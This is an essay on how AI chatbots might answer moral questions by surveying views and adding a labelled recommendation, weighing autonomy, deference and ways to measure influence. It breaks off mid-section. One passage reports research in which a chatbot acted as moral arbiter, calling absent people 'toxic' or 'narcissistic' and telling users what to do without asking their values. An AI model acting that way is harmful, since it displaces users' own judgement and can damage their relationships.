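# AI moral advice that surveys the views and adds a labelled recommendation

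## What a hybrid answer is and the choices it involves

Richter (2026) notes in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that people often, and mostly quietly, bring moral questions to AI chatbots, although nobody developed these systems for that purpose. A chatbot can reply by naming one option as best, or by setting out the main positions and the reasons for each. A hybrid answer combines this survey of views with a recommendation, the option the AI itself says is best. Some wording or layout, called the flag, marks the recommendation as the AI's own view and separates it from the survey.

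Consider an invented case. A woman promised her father that he would never go into a care home. He now has dementia and has twice wandered out at night. She asks an AI whether to break the promise. A verdict-only answer might run:

> Yes, breaking it is the right choice. When you made that promise, neither of you knew what his illness would do. He is no longer safe at home at night, and his safety matters more than keeping the promise.

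A survey-only answer might run:

> Some people think the promise binds you even more now because he can no longer release you from it. Others think the promise was always about his welfare and no longer binds you once living at home puts him in danger. Others would ask what you owe yourself and the rest of the family, and how long you can keep listening for the door.

And a hybrid answer:

> One of the main views is that the promise binds you all the more now, because he can no longer release you from it. Another is that the promise was always about his welfare, so it no longer binds you once living at home puts him in danger. This is only my view, but I would start looking for a care home. I am fairly confident, but not certain. I would recommend something else if a night carer could keep him safe at home, or if you believe a promise to a parent must be kept whatever the consequences.

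The verdict-only answer also gives reasons, but they all support the same conclusion, so the daughter never learns that a thoughtful person might keep the promise. The hybrid answer flags the AI's own view in one short sentence. Without that sentence, she could not easily tell where other people's views end and the AI's begins.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, use "hybrid" differently, for a way of building human morality into an AI that is an alternative to purely top-down and bottom-up methods. Their term describes how engineers build a system, and a system built by any method could give a hybrid answer in the sense used here.

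### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers proposed AI moral advisers some years before chatbots could discuss moral questions. The best-known design comes from *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017). The user supplies the moral criteria, and the software gathers the facts, checks the available options against those criteria and names the option that meets them best. The paper's examples are everyday choices, such as where someone who cares about animals should eat, or which bin someone who cares about the environment should use to get her cup recycled. Few people can state their principles on demand, so the software could also ask the user what she finds right in various circumstances and infer her rules from the answers. A panel of moral experts would set limits so that the software would not, for instance, advise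 anyone to steal.

Giubilini and Savulescu based their model on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows all the non-moral facts and has no stake in the outcome, no passions and no inconsistencies. They dropped one feature, the observer's absolute judgments. Their advisor makes only conditional recommendations: if these are your principles, then you ought to do this. They think the condition respects the user's autonomy (roughly, her standing to decide for herself).

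They also suggest a variant in which the software offers a range of options, marks the one closest to the user's standards and ranks the rest. This is the closest early proposal to a hybrid answer, but it is not quite one. The daughter would get a list of options (care home, night carer, moving in with him) in order of fit, but no account of why people disagree about promises. The top option would be the best by her standards, with no claim that the AI itself favours it.

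The design also has trouble with a case like hers. To advise her, the software has to know how she ranks keeping her word against keeping her father safe, and that ranking is what she is asking about. Questions about other cases might help, but Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that they would help much. Drawing on moral psychology, they argue that people do not have one stable set of values for software to read off. People construct their preferences as the occasion requires, and the framing of a question changes the result. Liu and colleagues liken the user to the young man in Sartre's story, equally torn between going to war and staying at home. The argument may go too far, since a person can waver about promises and still hold steadily that her father must not come to harm in the street. For hard choices, though, it seems right to distrust any ranking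 that the user entered in advance.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, raise two different objections. The first is that the user is too passive. Once she has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the result. She need not understand how the advice follows from her values, and if the machine broke down she might decide no better than before she had it. The second is that the machine treats her values as fixed and never encourages her to question them. Giubilini and Savulescu had partly anticipated this. Suppose a user enters utilitarian principles and the advisor tells her to give most of her income to charity. The advice will clash with her intuitions, and she may go back and revise either them or her principles. That seems plausible, but it works only when there is such a clash, so a daughter who hears what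 she already half wanted to hear has no such prompt to reconsider.

Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant instead, which questions the user rather than giving her verdicts. She opens the conversation and makes the final decision. Before she decides, the software checks her factual claims, points out ambiguous terms, looks for faulty inferences and inconsistencies, and tells her about the main theoretical positions on the issue. It can also tell her when her view is far from common sense or the law, and warn her that she is short of sleep. Once she has decided, it can advise her on how to carry out the decision.

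In the care-home case, she might begin with "I have to keep my promise". The assistant might ask whether her father meant any residential home or only the ward where he once visited a friend, why she thinks he can be safe at home, and whether she would hold her brother to the same promise. It would not tell her what it would do. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) later defended this kind of design, arguing that AI should increase a person's capacity to decide reflectively for herself and should not try to change her behaviour directly.

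The survey of views also has precedents. *AI moral enhancement* proposes a set of AI interlocutors whose points of view differ because each is trained in a different wisdom tradition. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) imagine a woman, Flora, who cannot decide whether to give up meat, and an assistant that gives her arguments for vegetarianism, for veganism and for continuing to eat meat. The assistant would base those arguments on values Flora already has (utilitarian arguments if she is a utilitarian), so its survey would be narrower than one that includes the views of people unlike her.

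The proposal closest to present-day chatbots comes from Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. After finding in an experiment that ChatGPT's advice swayed people's moral judgements, they argued that chatbots are not moral agents and should decline any question whose answer requires a moral stance. They added that a chatbot would ideally give arguments on both sides, along with a caveat. They acknowledged that a developer can easily train a chatbot to recognise the trolley problem, the textbook dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, but that everyday dilemmas are many and subtle, and the chatbot may not notice them. The daughter, for example, might just ask for a list of homes nearby that take dementia patients, without ever mentioning a promise.

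Krügel and colleagues wanted AI moral advice to survey the views without recommending one. A hybrid answer keeps the survey but restores the recommendation. Whether this is wise depends a good deal on how the designer restores it.

### What a designer can vary

The sample hybrid answer above already contains four design decisions, and each could have gone another way.

Its recommendation is positioned after the survey. The same sentence could have opened the answer, with the survey following as background, or appeared in a separate box that the daughter has to open.

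The recommendation also comes without her specifically asking for it. She asked whether to break the promise, which some people would read as a request for a verdict and others as a request for help thinking it through. In an on-request design, the AI would survey the views, offer to recommend an option, and do so only if she accepted.

"Fairly confident" is a confidence label, a word or number for how firmly the AI holds the recommendation or how well the reasons support it. These can differ, and it is unclear which one the label in the sample describes. A designer could replace the label with "70%" or leave it out.

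The closing sentence of the sample contains two reversal conditions, which are things that would change the recommendation if they were true. The one about the night carer is factual, and she can check it. The other, that a promise stands whatever the consequences, is a priority among values, and only she can say whether she holds it. This second kind of condition resembles the artificial moral advisor's "if these are your principles", but the advisor needs her values before it can recommend anything, while a reversal condition lets her discover, as she reads the recommendation, that she disagrees with what it is based on.

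The features are not fully independent. A recommendation given only on request will nearly always come after the survey, so a designer who compares it with one that opens the answer is changing both its position and whether the user has to ask for it.

### Anchoring, deference and reliance

A designer choosing among these options needs to know how the recommendation will affect the daughter's own judgement. It can have several different effects, which people tend to treat as the same.

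Anchoring happens when a judgement moves toward a position because someone presented it, and moves further than the reasons given for it warrant. Suppose you are about to guess that a second-hand bicycle is worth 150, but a friend who knows nothing about bicycles suggests 400, and you say 220 instead. You don't trust your friend on bicycles and would deny having listened, but the suggestion still raised your guess. If your friend were a bicycle dealer, some of that increase would be sensible, and only the excess would count as anchoring.

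Deference is adopting a view because the adviser holds it, rather than because one has weighed the adviser's reasons. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) gives the example of Sonja and Rahij, who are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it has started to rain. If he tells Sonja and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks, she forms the same belief from what she sees, which the paper calls inspiration. If Sonja later finds out that Rahij is untrustworthy, she no longer has grounds for thinking that it rained, unless she looked for herself.

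Many philosophers find it odd to defer to someone else about right and wrong, though not about whether it will rain. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* discusses a man called Sam who asks a friend what to do, hears that he should save a child, believes it and saves the child. It would not have seemed odd if he had asked for the shortest way to the lake or where to buy a suit. But Routley (2024) reports in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem* that the philosopher Hills thinks moral advice can be acceptable even where relying on moral testimony, the bare word of another person, is not.

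Reliance, the broadest of the terms, means acting on the advice or adopting it, whatever the cause. Suppose a satnav tells two drivers to turn left, and both do. One turns because the satnav said so, and the other because she checked the map, saw the queue ahead and agreed. Both relied on the advice, and someone counting cars at the junction could not tell them apart. Likewise, counting how many users choose the option an AI recommended does not show why they chose it.

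The second driver followed advice without deferring, and O'Neill and colleagues show how the same can happen with a moral question. Flora is visiting her grandmother, who has cooked a meat dish, and the assistant recommends that she eat it. She might eat it only because the assistant said so, which would leave her no better able to handle the next such meal. Or the assistant might help her see that her grandmother has gone to some trouble and that accepting the dish is a way of showing respect. The assistant would then have helped cause her decision, but she would have made it for reasons that are now her own.

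The daughter, for example, might read that the promise was always about her father's welfare, think back to the evening when she made it, and decide that this is true. If she then starts visiting care homes, she has followed the AI's recommendation without deferring to it. She might instead visit them while still believing that she is wronging him, because she is exhausted and needs to settle the matter. This is also reliance, but it is not deference in the sense used here, because she has not adopted the AI's view.

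A rough test of whether she deferred to the chatbot is to imagine that she learns the next morning that it picked its recommendation at random. If she would stick with her decision and can say why, she was not deferring. She may still have been anchored, because even if her reasons are good and her own, she may have weighed them with "care home" already in mind.

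## Whether to add a recommendation to the survey of views

The usual reason for stopping at the survey is that a recommendation would interfere with the user's autonomy. But "autonomy" has several meanings, and a recommendation threatens some kinds of autonomy far more than others. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers in human-computer interaction use the word and suggests ways to use it more precisely. For moral advice, four meanings are worth separating.

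### Four meanings of autonomy

The simplest is control over the decision, which the daughter has if her own choice settles where her father lives. None of the three sample answers takes that away from her. She can read "I would start looking for a care home" and still ring an agency about night carers. She would lose some control if the AI emailed care homes in her name, but then it would be acting for her rather than just advising her.

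Autonomy can also mean acting on reasons one has weighed, which someone with complete control over a choice may still fail to do. *Patient management and patient autonomy*, a German paper on medical ethics, argues that formal freedom to choose is not enough, and that an autonomous decision must also be reasonably well informed, intelligible and in line with the patient's own values. An answer that gives only a verdict does badly by this standard because it leaves out the reasons, which the survey supplies. Adding a recommendation to the survey removes none of those reasons, but it does give a tired person an excuse to stop weighing them.

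Another consideration is freedom from hidden influence. Suppose the company behind the chatbot takes a fee from a chain of care homes, or the survey describes the father's night-time wandering vividly and the promise in one dry line. The daughter could weigh every reason she was given and still reach the conclusion somebody else had steered her towards. A flag helps because she then knows that the AI favours a care home, but she can't tell from it how far that knowledge has already moved her. O'Neill and colleagues regard some outside influence as inescapable in AI ethics assistants.

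Finally, a person may want to keep the ability to judge for herself, which depends more on how she uses AI over the next ten years than on tonight's answer. If the daughter also asks the AI about her father's money, his treatment and her quarrel with her brother, she may get steadily worse at answering such questions herself. Buijsman argues that AI decision support can erode a person's autonomy in a particular domain over time, partly because her values may shift without her noticing and partly because she has no reliable sign of when the system has failed. Unlike a driver whose satnav leads her to a locked gate, the daughter may never find out that the advice was bad.

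Protecting a user's ability to judge can conflict with respecting her control over how she decides. Suppose that after reading the survey she types, "Please just tell me what you would do", and the AI declines because working it out for herself will make her better at such decisions. The AI may well be right about that, but she had decided to make this choice with advice, and it has overruled her for her own good. That makes the refusal paternalistic, even though people often raise that objection to recommendations.

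Having more reasons can also leave people feeling less in control. In a study by a team that included Hani, Islam and Mouloua, 557 business students made organisational decisions with recommendations from an AI. Those who received detailed rationales reported less autonomy than those who received a minimal explanation. The study measured how much control students felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had, and an organisational decision differs from one about a promise to a parent. Still, a designer who judged answers only by asking users how free they felt might cut the reasons.

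### The argument for leaving the recommendation out

Krügel and colleagues' preference for arguments without a stance suggests a short argument:

1. A recommendation moves people whether or not the reasons for it are good.
2. A choice that someone has moved in this way is less the chooser's own.
3. The survey already gives the user all the help she needs.

So the AI should give the survey and stop.

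Recommendations clearly influence people. *Dissociated Responses to AI*, by Aydin and Malle, reports two survey studies in which an AI's advice persuaded people as strongly as a human adviser's did. But this is a reason to drop the recommendation only if the rest of the answer has no such effect, and a survey can influence people too, because whoever writes it has to choose which views count as the main ones, which comes last and how much space each gets. The sample survey-only answer ended by asking how long the daughter could "keep listening for the door". That phrase is the most vivid in the answer and favours the care home, but nothing in the answer warns her of this.

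If an AI leans toward one option, leaving out the recommendation may just push that leaning into the survey, where it is harder to see. A flagged recommendation at least steers the daughter openly, since she knows which way the AI leans and can reread the survey with that in mind. But the survey in a hybrid answer can still be tilted, and the flag may make it look more neutral than it is by seeming to confine the AI's opinion to one sentence.

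The claim that an influenced choice is less one's own is too broad if it covers every kind of influence. If the daughter asked her aunt, or a nurse who has looked after people with dementia, and did what they suggested, few people would say she had given up her autonomy. *Basic psychological needs satisfaction of stroke patients* calls willingly relying on someone else "autonomous dependence". One 80-year-old patient said he would always listen to a good friend who was a doctor and a professor, and the researchers treated his willingness as a form of autonomy.

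The comparison is limited because that man knew his friend and had presumably seen some of his advice turn out well, whereas the daughter may have opened the chatbot just because it was available. It also matters that she asked for advice. Asking for advice is an ordinary part of making a decision, but a woman who wanted only a list of nearby homes and got an opinion on her promise would not have invited that influence.

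The weakest of the three premises is that the survey gives all the help anyone needs. Another patient in the stroke research, a man of 66, had been in hospital for months. He knew that rehabilitation would go better if he stayed, but he also thought he might recover well at home because he would feel better there. He said he didn't know how to make a decision, and a survey would have told him what he already knew.

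He doesn't seem unusual. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports that competing moral considerations often lead people to withhold judgement. Its example is an employee who refuses to help a colleague known for selfishness, which could be fair or vindictive. Readers can leave that question open without consequence, but while the daughter hesitates, her father spends another night at home, where he can open the front door.

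For someone in this position, the survey lists safety and the promise as considerations, and a recommendation shows one way to weigh them against each other and reach a decision. She may adopt it, or she may find that it disappoints her and learn something about what she wanted. But some people who are stuck would do better to sleep on it, and a recommendation might lead them to decide sooner.

Genetic counsellors have long faced this choice, because their profession's norm is to inform patients without directing them. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* reports a survey of 35 Polish clinical geneticists. Twenty-two thought a counsellor could sometimes be directive, for instance where leaving the decision to the patient might turn out badly, and 13 thought the norm had no exceptions. The more experienced geneticists were more likely to say it had none. With only 35 respondents,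 that could mean many things, but it gives some reason to doubt that only beginners insist on neutrality.

### What deference costs

The possibility that the daughter might defer to a recommendation is a better objection than the claim that influence is bad. The philosopher Alison Hills explained what would be wrong with deferring in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, begins to wonder whether it is wrong, and simply takes a trustworthy friend's word that it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding, which for Hills includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about similar cases.

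The daughter would soon need this understanding. When her father says "you promised", she will need an answer, and "the chatbot recommended it" is a bad one. Her brother may want reasons too. Three months later the home may ask whether to lock her father's door at night, which again sets his safety against his wishes, and if she deferred the first time, she will be no better prepared. Hills also thinks that a person who only defers is badly placed to do the right thing for the right reasons, so the daughter could choose well and still miss something morally important.

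However, people often defer to experts and are usually right to. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* argues that in medicine it makes good sense for a novice to defer where the expert has relevant expertise, and it treats expertise as requiring both skill and access to the evidence. The AI may well have better information than the daughter about how dementia progresses, but it wasn't present when she made the promise and has no information on whether her father feared all care homes or just one. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone is an expert on how much weight a promise should have.

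A sentence like "his safety matters more than the promise" is therefore awkward to defer to, because it combines a judgement about risk with a ranking of values. A recommendation that separates them ("he is likely to wander again, and I would put his safety first") lets her accept the AI's judgement of the risk, if she has reason to trust it, and decide the ranking herself.

Hills's objection counts against deferring, and a user can read a recommendation without deferring to it, though it is less certain that she will. O'Neill and colleagues warn that AI ethics assistants may prompt users to adopt beliefs and make decisions without adequate reasons. They also distinguish giving advice from facilitating a person's own thinking, as when the assistant only reminds Flora to consider her grandmother's feelings. A hybrid answer does some of both. Its survey can help the daughter think, but only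 if she reads it, and at two in the morning she may well skip to the recommendation.

### What users say they want

The evidence on what people want from advisers is mixed. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 participants. The experiments compared advisers who gave "autonomy" with advisers who gave "paternalistic" advice, though the paternalism was mild. In a typical scenario, a doctor explains that two procedures carry different risks and that either could turn out well, then recommends one or tells the patient that the choice is hers. This is close to comparing an answer that surveys the views and adds a recommendation with one that only surveys them, except that the adviser is human.

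Participants preferred the doctor who made a recommendation. In the first experiment, they rated this doctor higher than the one who left the choice to the patient, both for helpfulness (4.58 against 4.04 on a scale from 1 to 7) and for competence (5.08 against 4.68). They considered the two about equally ethical. When participants in another experiment read about both doctors side by side, 67.5% chose the one who recommended. The preference did not depend on whether the imagined patient had asked for a recommendation. Kassirer and colleagues also asked 127 physicians which approach patients would favour, and the physicians were split roughly evenly.

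One of the experiments is directly relevant to how much a good survey can achieve. Some of the advisers gave extra guidance by taking the advisee through similar past cases and the choices people had made in them.

| Mean helpfulness rating (1 to 7) | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra guidance | 4.31 | 5.07 |
| With extra guidance | 5.25 | 5.63 |

The recommendation still helped when the guidance was good, but only about half as much. An adviser who gave extra guidance and no recommendation scored slightly higher than one who gave a recommendation without the extra guidance. A designer with time to improve either the survey or the recommendation, but not both, might reasonably choose the survey.

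In the last experiment, participants made real choices between two raffles with different prizes and set the adviser's pay, up to 10 cents. Overall, recommending a raffle made no difference to the adviser's pay, but participants who had found the choice hard just before the advice arrived preferred the adviser who recommended one. Among those who had found it easy, the preference shrank and sometimes reversed. This fits the argument about users who stay stuck, but choosing a raffle is very different from making a decision about a dying parent, and none of the six experiments posed a moral question. They also measured what people thought of the adviser, which is weak evidence of whether people decided well or for their own reasons.

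Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026) report nearly the opposite for AI advisers in *Autonomy or Guidance*. They asked laypeople about four designs for advice on health and finance. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They favoured information with a recommendation from a human expert, but information only from an AI. Wiesenfeld and Nov conclude that people assign different roles to human experts and AI. On this evidence, many users would prefer an AI's survey of views without an added recommendation.

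It is unclear how stable that preference is. Wiesenfeld and Nov, quoted in the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, point out that many people keep using AI systems that make decisions for them, whatever they say about hypothetical cases. They also cite research in which people became almost as willing to follow an AI's advice as a human's once the AI seemed human-like. Most chatbots already sound somewhat human because they refer to themselves as "I".

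People who have just used an AI adviser may answer differently, too. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had people play bargaining games with three kinds of AI help, and the most popular kind recommended moves without being asked. But players in a bargaining game can use their score to judge whether the recommendations were good, and the daughter will have no score.

The topic also matters. MIT Sloan describes three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI, except when they would have to reveal something embarrassing. If the daughter is ashamed of how much she wants her evenings back, she may be asking a chatbot because she can't bring herself to ask her aunt. She might then want from the chatbot what she would have wanted from her aunt, including an opinion.

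People may also like a recommendation largely because they agree with it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from several AI advisers and then chose among them for new tasks. Their choices shifted toward advisers that had recommended decisions in line with their own values. Although this is a sensible way to pick an assistant, it is a poor way to find out whether a recommendation has helped someone think, because the daughter who most enjoys the advice may already have made up her mind before reading it.

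### AI as moral arbiter in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the best available picture of what can go wrong when people ask an AI for verdicts. They used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on whether they could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. In some, the user asked the AI to act as a moral arbiter, and it labelled people in her life "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told her what to do about the relationship without asking what she valued.

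Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, with the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, although rates were much higher in personal areas such as relationships. These figures describe potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. They did find some users who had sent messages the AI wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

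These conversations differ importantly from a hybrid answer about the care home. The AI gave a verdict without surveying the views, and it judged someone who wasn't there after hearing one side of the story. Sharma and colleagues also don't regard deference as harmful in itself, or think that losing a skill always disempowers people. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They make an exception for skills that a person needs in order to judge and act by her own values. Working out what one owes one's father seems to be such a skill, so the GPS example is little reassurance here.

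Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a weakness in relying on short-term preferences, or a robust human desire to defer. In either case, a company that trained its chatbot on such ratings might train it to give more verdicts. The finding also makes the results of Kassirer and colleagues harder to use, since people can be grateful for a recommendation that did not improve their own judgement.

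### What the developers' rules allow

Two of the largest developers have published relevant rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, though they concede that Claude may not always live up to them. They compare Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides of a dispute. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked directly, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic does not want it to lead to false balance.

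The rule only partly covers the daughter's question. Reasonable people disagree about it because their values differ, but it is not a hot-button or party-political issue. The rule seems to leave room for a labelled recommendation, particularly if she asks for one.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2025 edition that it has since revised, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists assuming an objective point of view among that edition's rules, as a default that the user can change. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the edition also prohibited steering users by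 selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives, so an answer that only surveys the views could break the rules too.

A chatbot that advises one woman about her father may give much the same advice to a hundred thousand people whose parents are in a similar condition. Advising one person would not normally count as promoting an agenda, but at that scale the chatbot's view of promises could start to look like one. A relative with strong opinions about care homes affects only one family. This difference in reach seems a good reason for an AI to be more reticent than a human adviser would need to be, even where its reasoning is just as good.

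### When a recommendation is worth adding

None of this supports a single rule for every question. A writer or designer can instead ask four things about the case in hand:

1. Is the decision the user's to make, and has she asked for help in making it?
2. Would she probably still be stuck after reading a fair survey?
3. Can the AI state its main reason in a form that she could check or reject?
4. Could the AI recommend something without taking a side in a public controversy or passing judgement on someone it has heard about from only one person?

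If the answer to any of these questions is no, the AI should give the survey without a recommendation. The care-home case passes, although nobody can be sure about the second question until the daughter has read the survey. A student's request for help with an essay on abortion fails on the first and last questions. So does the request of a man who asks only whether his sister, who has stopped returning his calls, is a narcissist. If he asked instead whether to write to her once more before giving up, the AI could recommend that he write, and it would not need to decide what kind of person she is.

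## How strongly a recommendation moves people, and how to measure it

If the care-home question passes those four tests, the AI tells the daughter that it would start looking for a home, and that sentence may influence her decision. A designer comparing two versions of the answer needs to know how much. People are poor judges of how far advice has moved them, so instead of asking them, researchers compare either the same person's judgements before and after the advice or the judgements of groups who received different advice.

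### Weight of advice and the opposite-recommendation test

When people answer with a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice. Suppose the daughter marks 30 on a scale from 0 (keep him at home) to 100 (move him to a home). The AI's advice amounts to 80, and after reading it she marks 50. She has moved 20 of the 50 points that separated her from the advice:

> weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first) = (50 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.4

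She would score 0 if she ignored the advice, 1 if she adopted it completely, and below 0 if she moved away from it. The formula is undefined when her first judgement equals the advice, and it can give extreme scores when the two are close. If she started at 78 and ended at 83, her weight of advice would be 2.5, although she had barely changed her mind.

Different patterns of response can also produce the same average. A mean of 0.4 could result from everyone moving two-fifths of the way towards the advice, or from four people in ten adopting it fully and the rest ignoring it. A designer worried about deference should be much more concerned by the second pattern.

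A bigger difficulty for moral advice is that chatbots rarely attach a number to it. A researcher has to guess whether "I would start looking for a care home" means 80 or 100. Choosing 100 instead of 80 lowers the daughter's weight of advice from 0.4 to 0.29, even though her response is the same.

For yes-or-no verdicts, it is simpler to give opposite recommendations to two randomly formed groups and compare their answers. Suppose the AI recommends a care home to one group and keeping him at home to the other. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second say the daughter should choose the care home, the gap is 20 points. This opposite-recommendation test doesn't require an initial judgement or numerical advice. Other influences on people's answers, such as their own experience of care homes, should affect both groups about equally and cancel out.

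The gap doesn't show which group's opinion shifted, or from what starting point. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other favour the care home, each recommendation may have shifted opinion by 10 points from an even split. It's also possible that 40% would have favoured the care home without any recommendation, and that only the recommendation in its favour had an effect.

### Why overreliance needs an answer key

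Studies of AI advice on factual tasks often report overreliance, which usually means following the AI when it is wrong. If an AI misses a fracture on an X-ray and the doctor agrees with it, a later scan can show that she relied on it too much.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise this way of counting. They argue that it fails to separate misjudging how often the AI is right from choosing badly between its answer and one's own in a particular case. They instead use a person's reliance level, the probability that she goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own answer. She over-relies if this level is higher than that of an ideally rational person choosing between the same two answers.

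The reliance level carries over quite well to moral questions. If the AI recommends breaking a promise, for example, a researcher could count how many of the people who first wanted to keep it switched after reading the AI's answer. The count would leave out people who already agreed with the AI, because their final answers don't show whether they would follow it.

Guo and colleagues' method for identifying overreliance does not work for moral advice. They find the rational level of reliance by scoring each choice against the truth, and nobody has an answer key for whether a promise outweighs a father's safety. If 40% of people switch after a recommendation, that could be too many or too few. Weight of advice has the same problem. When people estimate quantities, researchers know the true values, so they can say that people stick too closely to their first guesses.

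Parts of a hybrid answer can be plainly wrong. "He is likely to wander again" is a prediction, and a researcher could measure overreliance on it in the usual way. Some moral advice is also bad by almost anyone's standards, such as advice to lock him in alone for the weekend. But where thoughtful people disagree about how to rank the values, a researcher can only check whether users respond to something that shouldn't matter, such as which of two defensible recommendations they were randomly given.

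### Advice about the trolley problem

Krügel and colleagues could run something close to this test in December 2022 because ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. They had asked it, in varying words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They showed each participant one of six such answers, then asked for a judgement on one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, one can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the bridge version, one can stop it only by pushing a large stranger into its path. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a human moral advisor.

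The advice shifted judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports that 63% of people whom ChatGPT advised to make the sacrifice thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those it advised not to, a gap of 38 points. When the same advice appeared under the moral advisor's name, the figures were 72% and 17%.

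These are large effects for a few sentences of text, but they come from attentive readers. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people and, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. This is reasonable for measuring how advice affects people who take it in. Someone skimming a chatbot's answer on a phone may miss the recommendation, so the effects on ordinary users could be smaller.

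Participants also said whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said they would. The 20% who admitted a change could be enough to explain the 38-point gap between the two groups, which could arise if, on average across the groups, only 19% of people had changed their judgement because of the advice. Participants' answers about what they would have said without advice are better evidence of whether they underestimated its influence. If everyone had been right about whether the advice changed their judgement, these answers would have been much the same in both groups. But the answers still followed the advice, and the effect was detectably smaller than on actual judgements only for the moral advisor in the bridge dilemma. Participants seem to have thought that others were easier to sway, since only 67% said the other participants would have made the same judgement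 without advice.

In the follow-up, Krügel and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence. They took two of the old answers, one for the sacrifice and one against, and made shorter versions that kept the recommendation but cut the argument. The analysis covered 1,269 people, all judging the bridge case. The percentages below show how many thought it right to push the stranger.

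| Named source | Argument included | Advised to sacrifice | Advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Advice moved people at least as much without an argument as with one. ChatGPT's gap was 11 points wider without an argument, although this could easily be chance. Each of ChatGPT's percentages comes from roughly 160 people, so the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 24 points. In this experiment, the arguments probably didn't add much to the effect of ChatGPT's recommendation.

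Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma want a way out of it and that any advice will do. They propose that people follow the advice first and persuade themselves afterwards that it was sound. As evidence, they note that people who had followed the advice found identical text more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than from the moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included an argument), even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues think these people rated the advice as more plausible to make up for ChatGPT's lesser authority. Another possible explanation is that people expect more from a moral advisor and are less impressed by the same paragraph. The published version of the paper, *Justification optional*, is more tentative and says only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

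Few people ask a chatbot whether to push a stranger off a bridge. Someone who reads such a question in a five-minute online survey can follow the advice without facing any consequences, while the daughter would have to live with her decision.

### Advice about everyday dilemmas

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used questions closer to hers. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants answered on a slider from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the altruistic one.

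In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice on each of six such dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, whoever they thought had written it. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, though, so a designer can't infer from low ratings of an AI that its advice has little effect.

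In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave some of them sensible help and others useless help. One person who asked about teammates not doing their share of a group project was told to try "daily interpretive dance sessions" and buy pot plants. Everyone then received advice on the original dilemma that appeared to come from AdviceAI but used the text from the first study, and they answered the dilemma again.

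Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale. This figure overstates the influence of the advice because it counts movement away from the advice the same as movement toward it. The net movement toward the advice, calculated from the paper's statistical model, was about 13 points.

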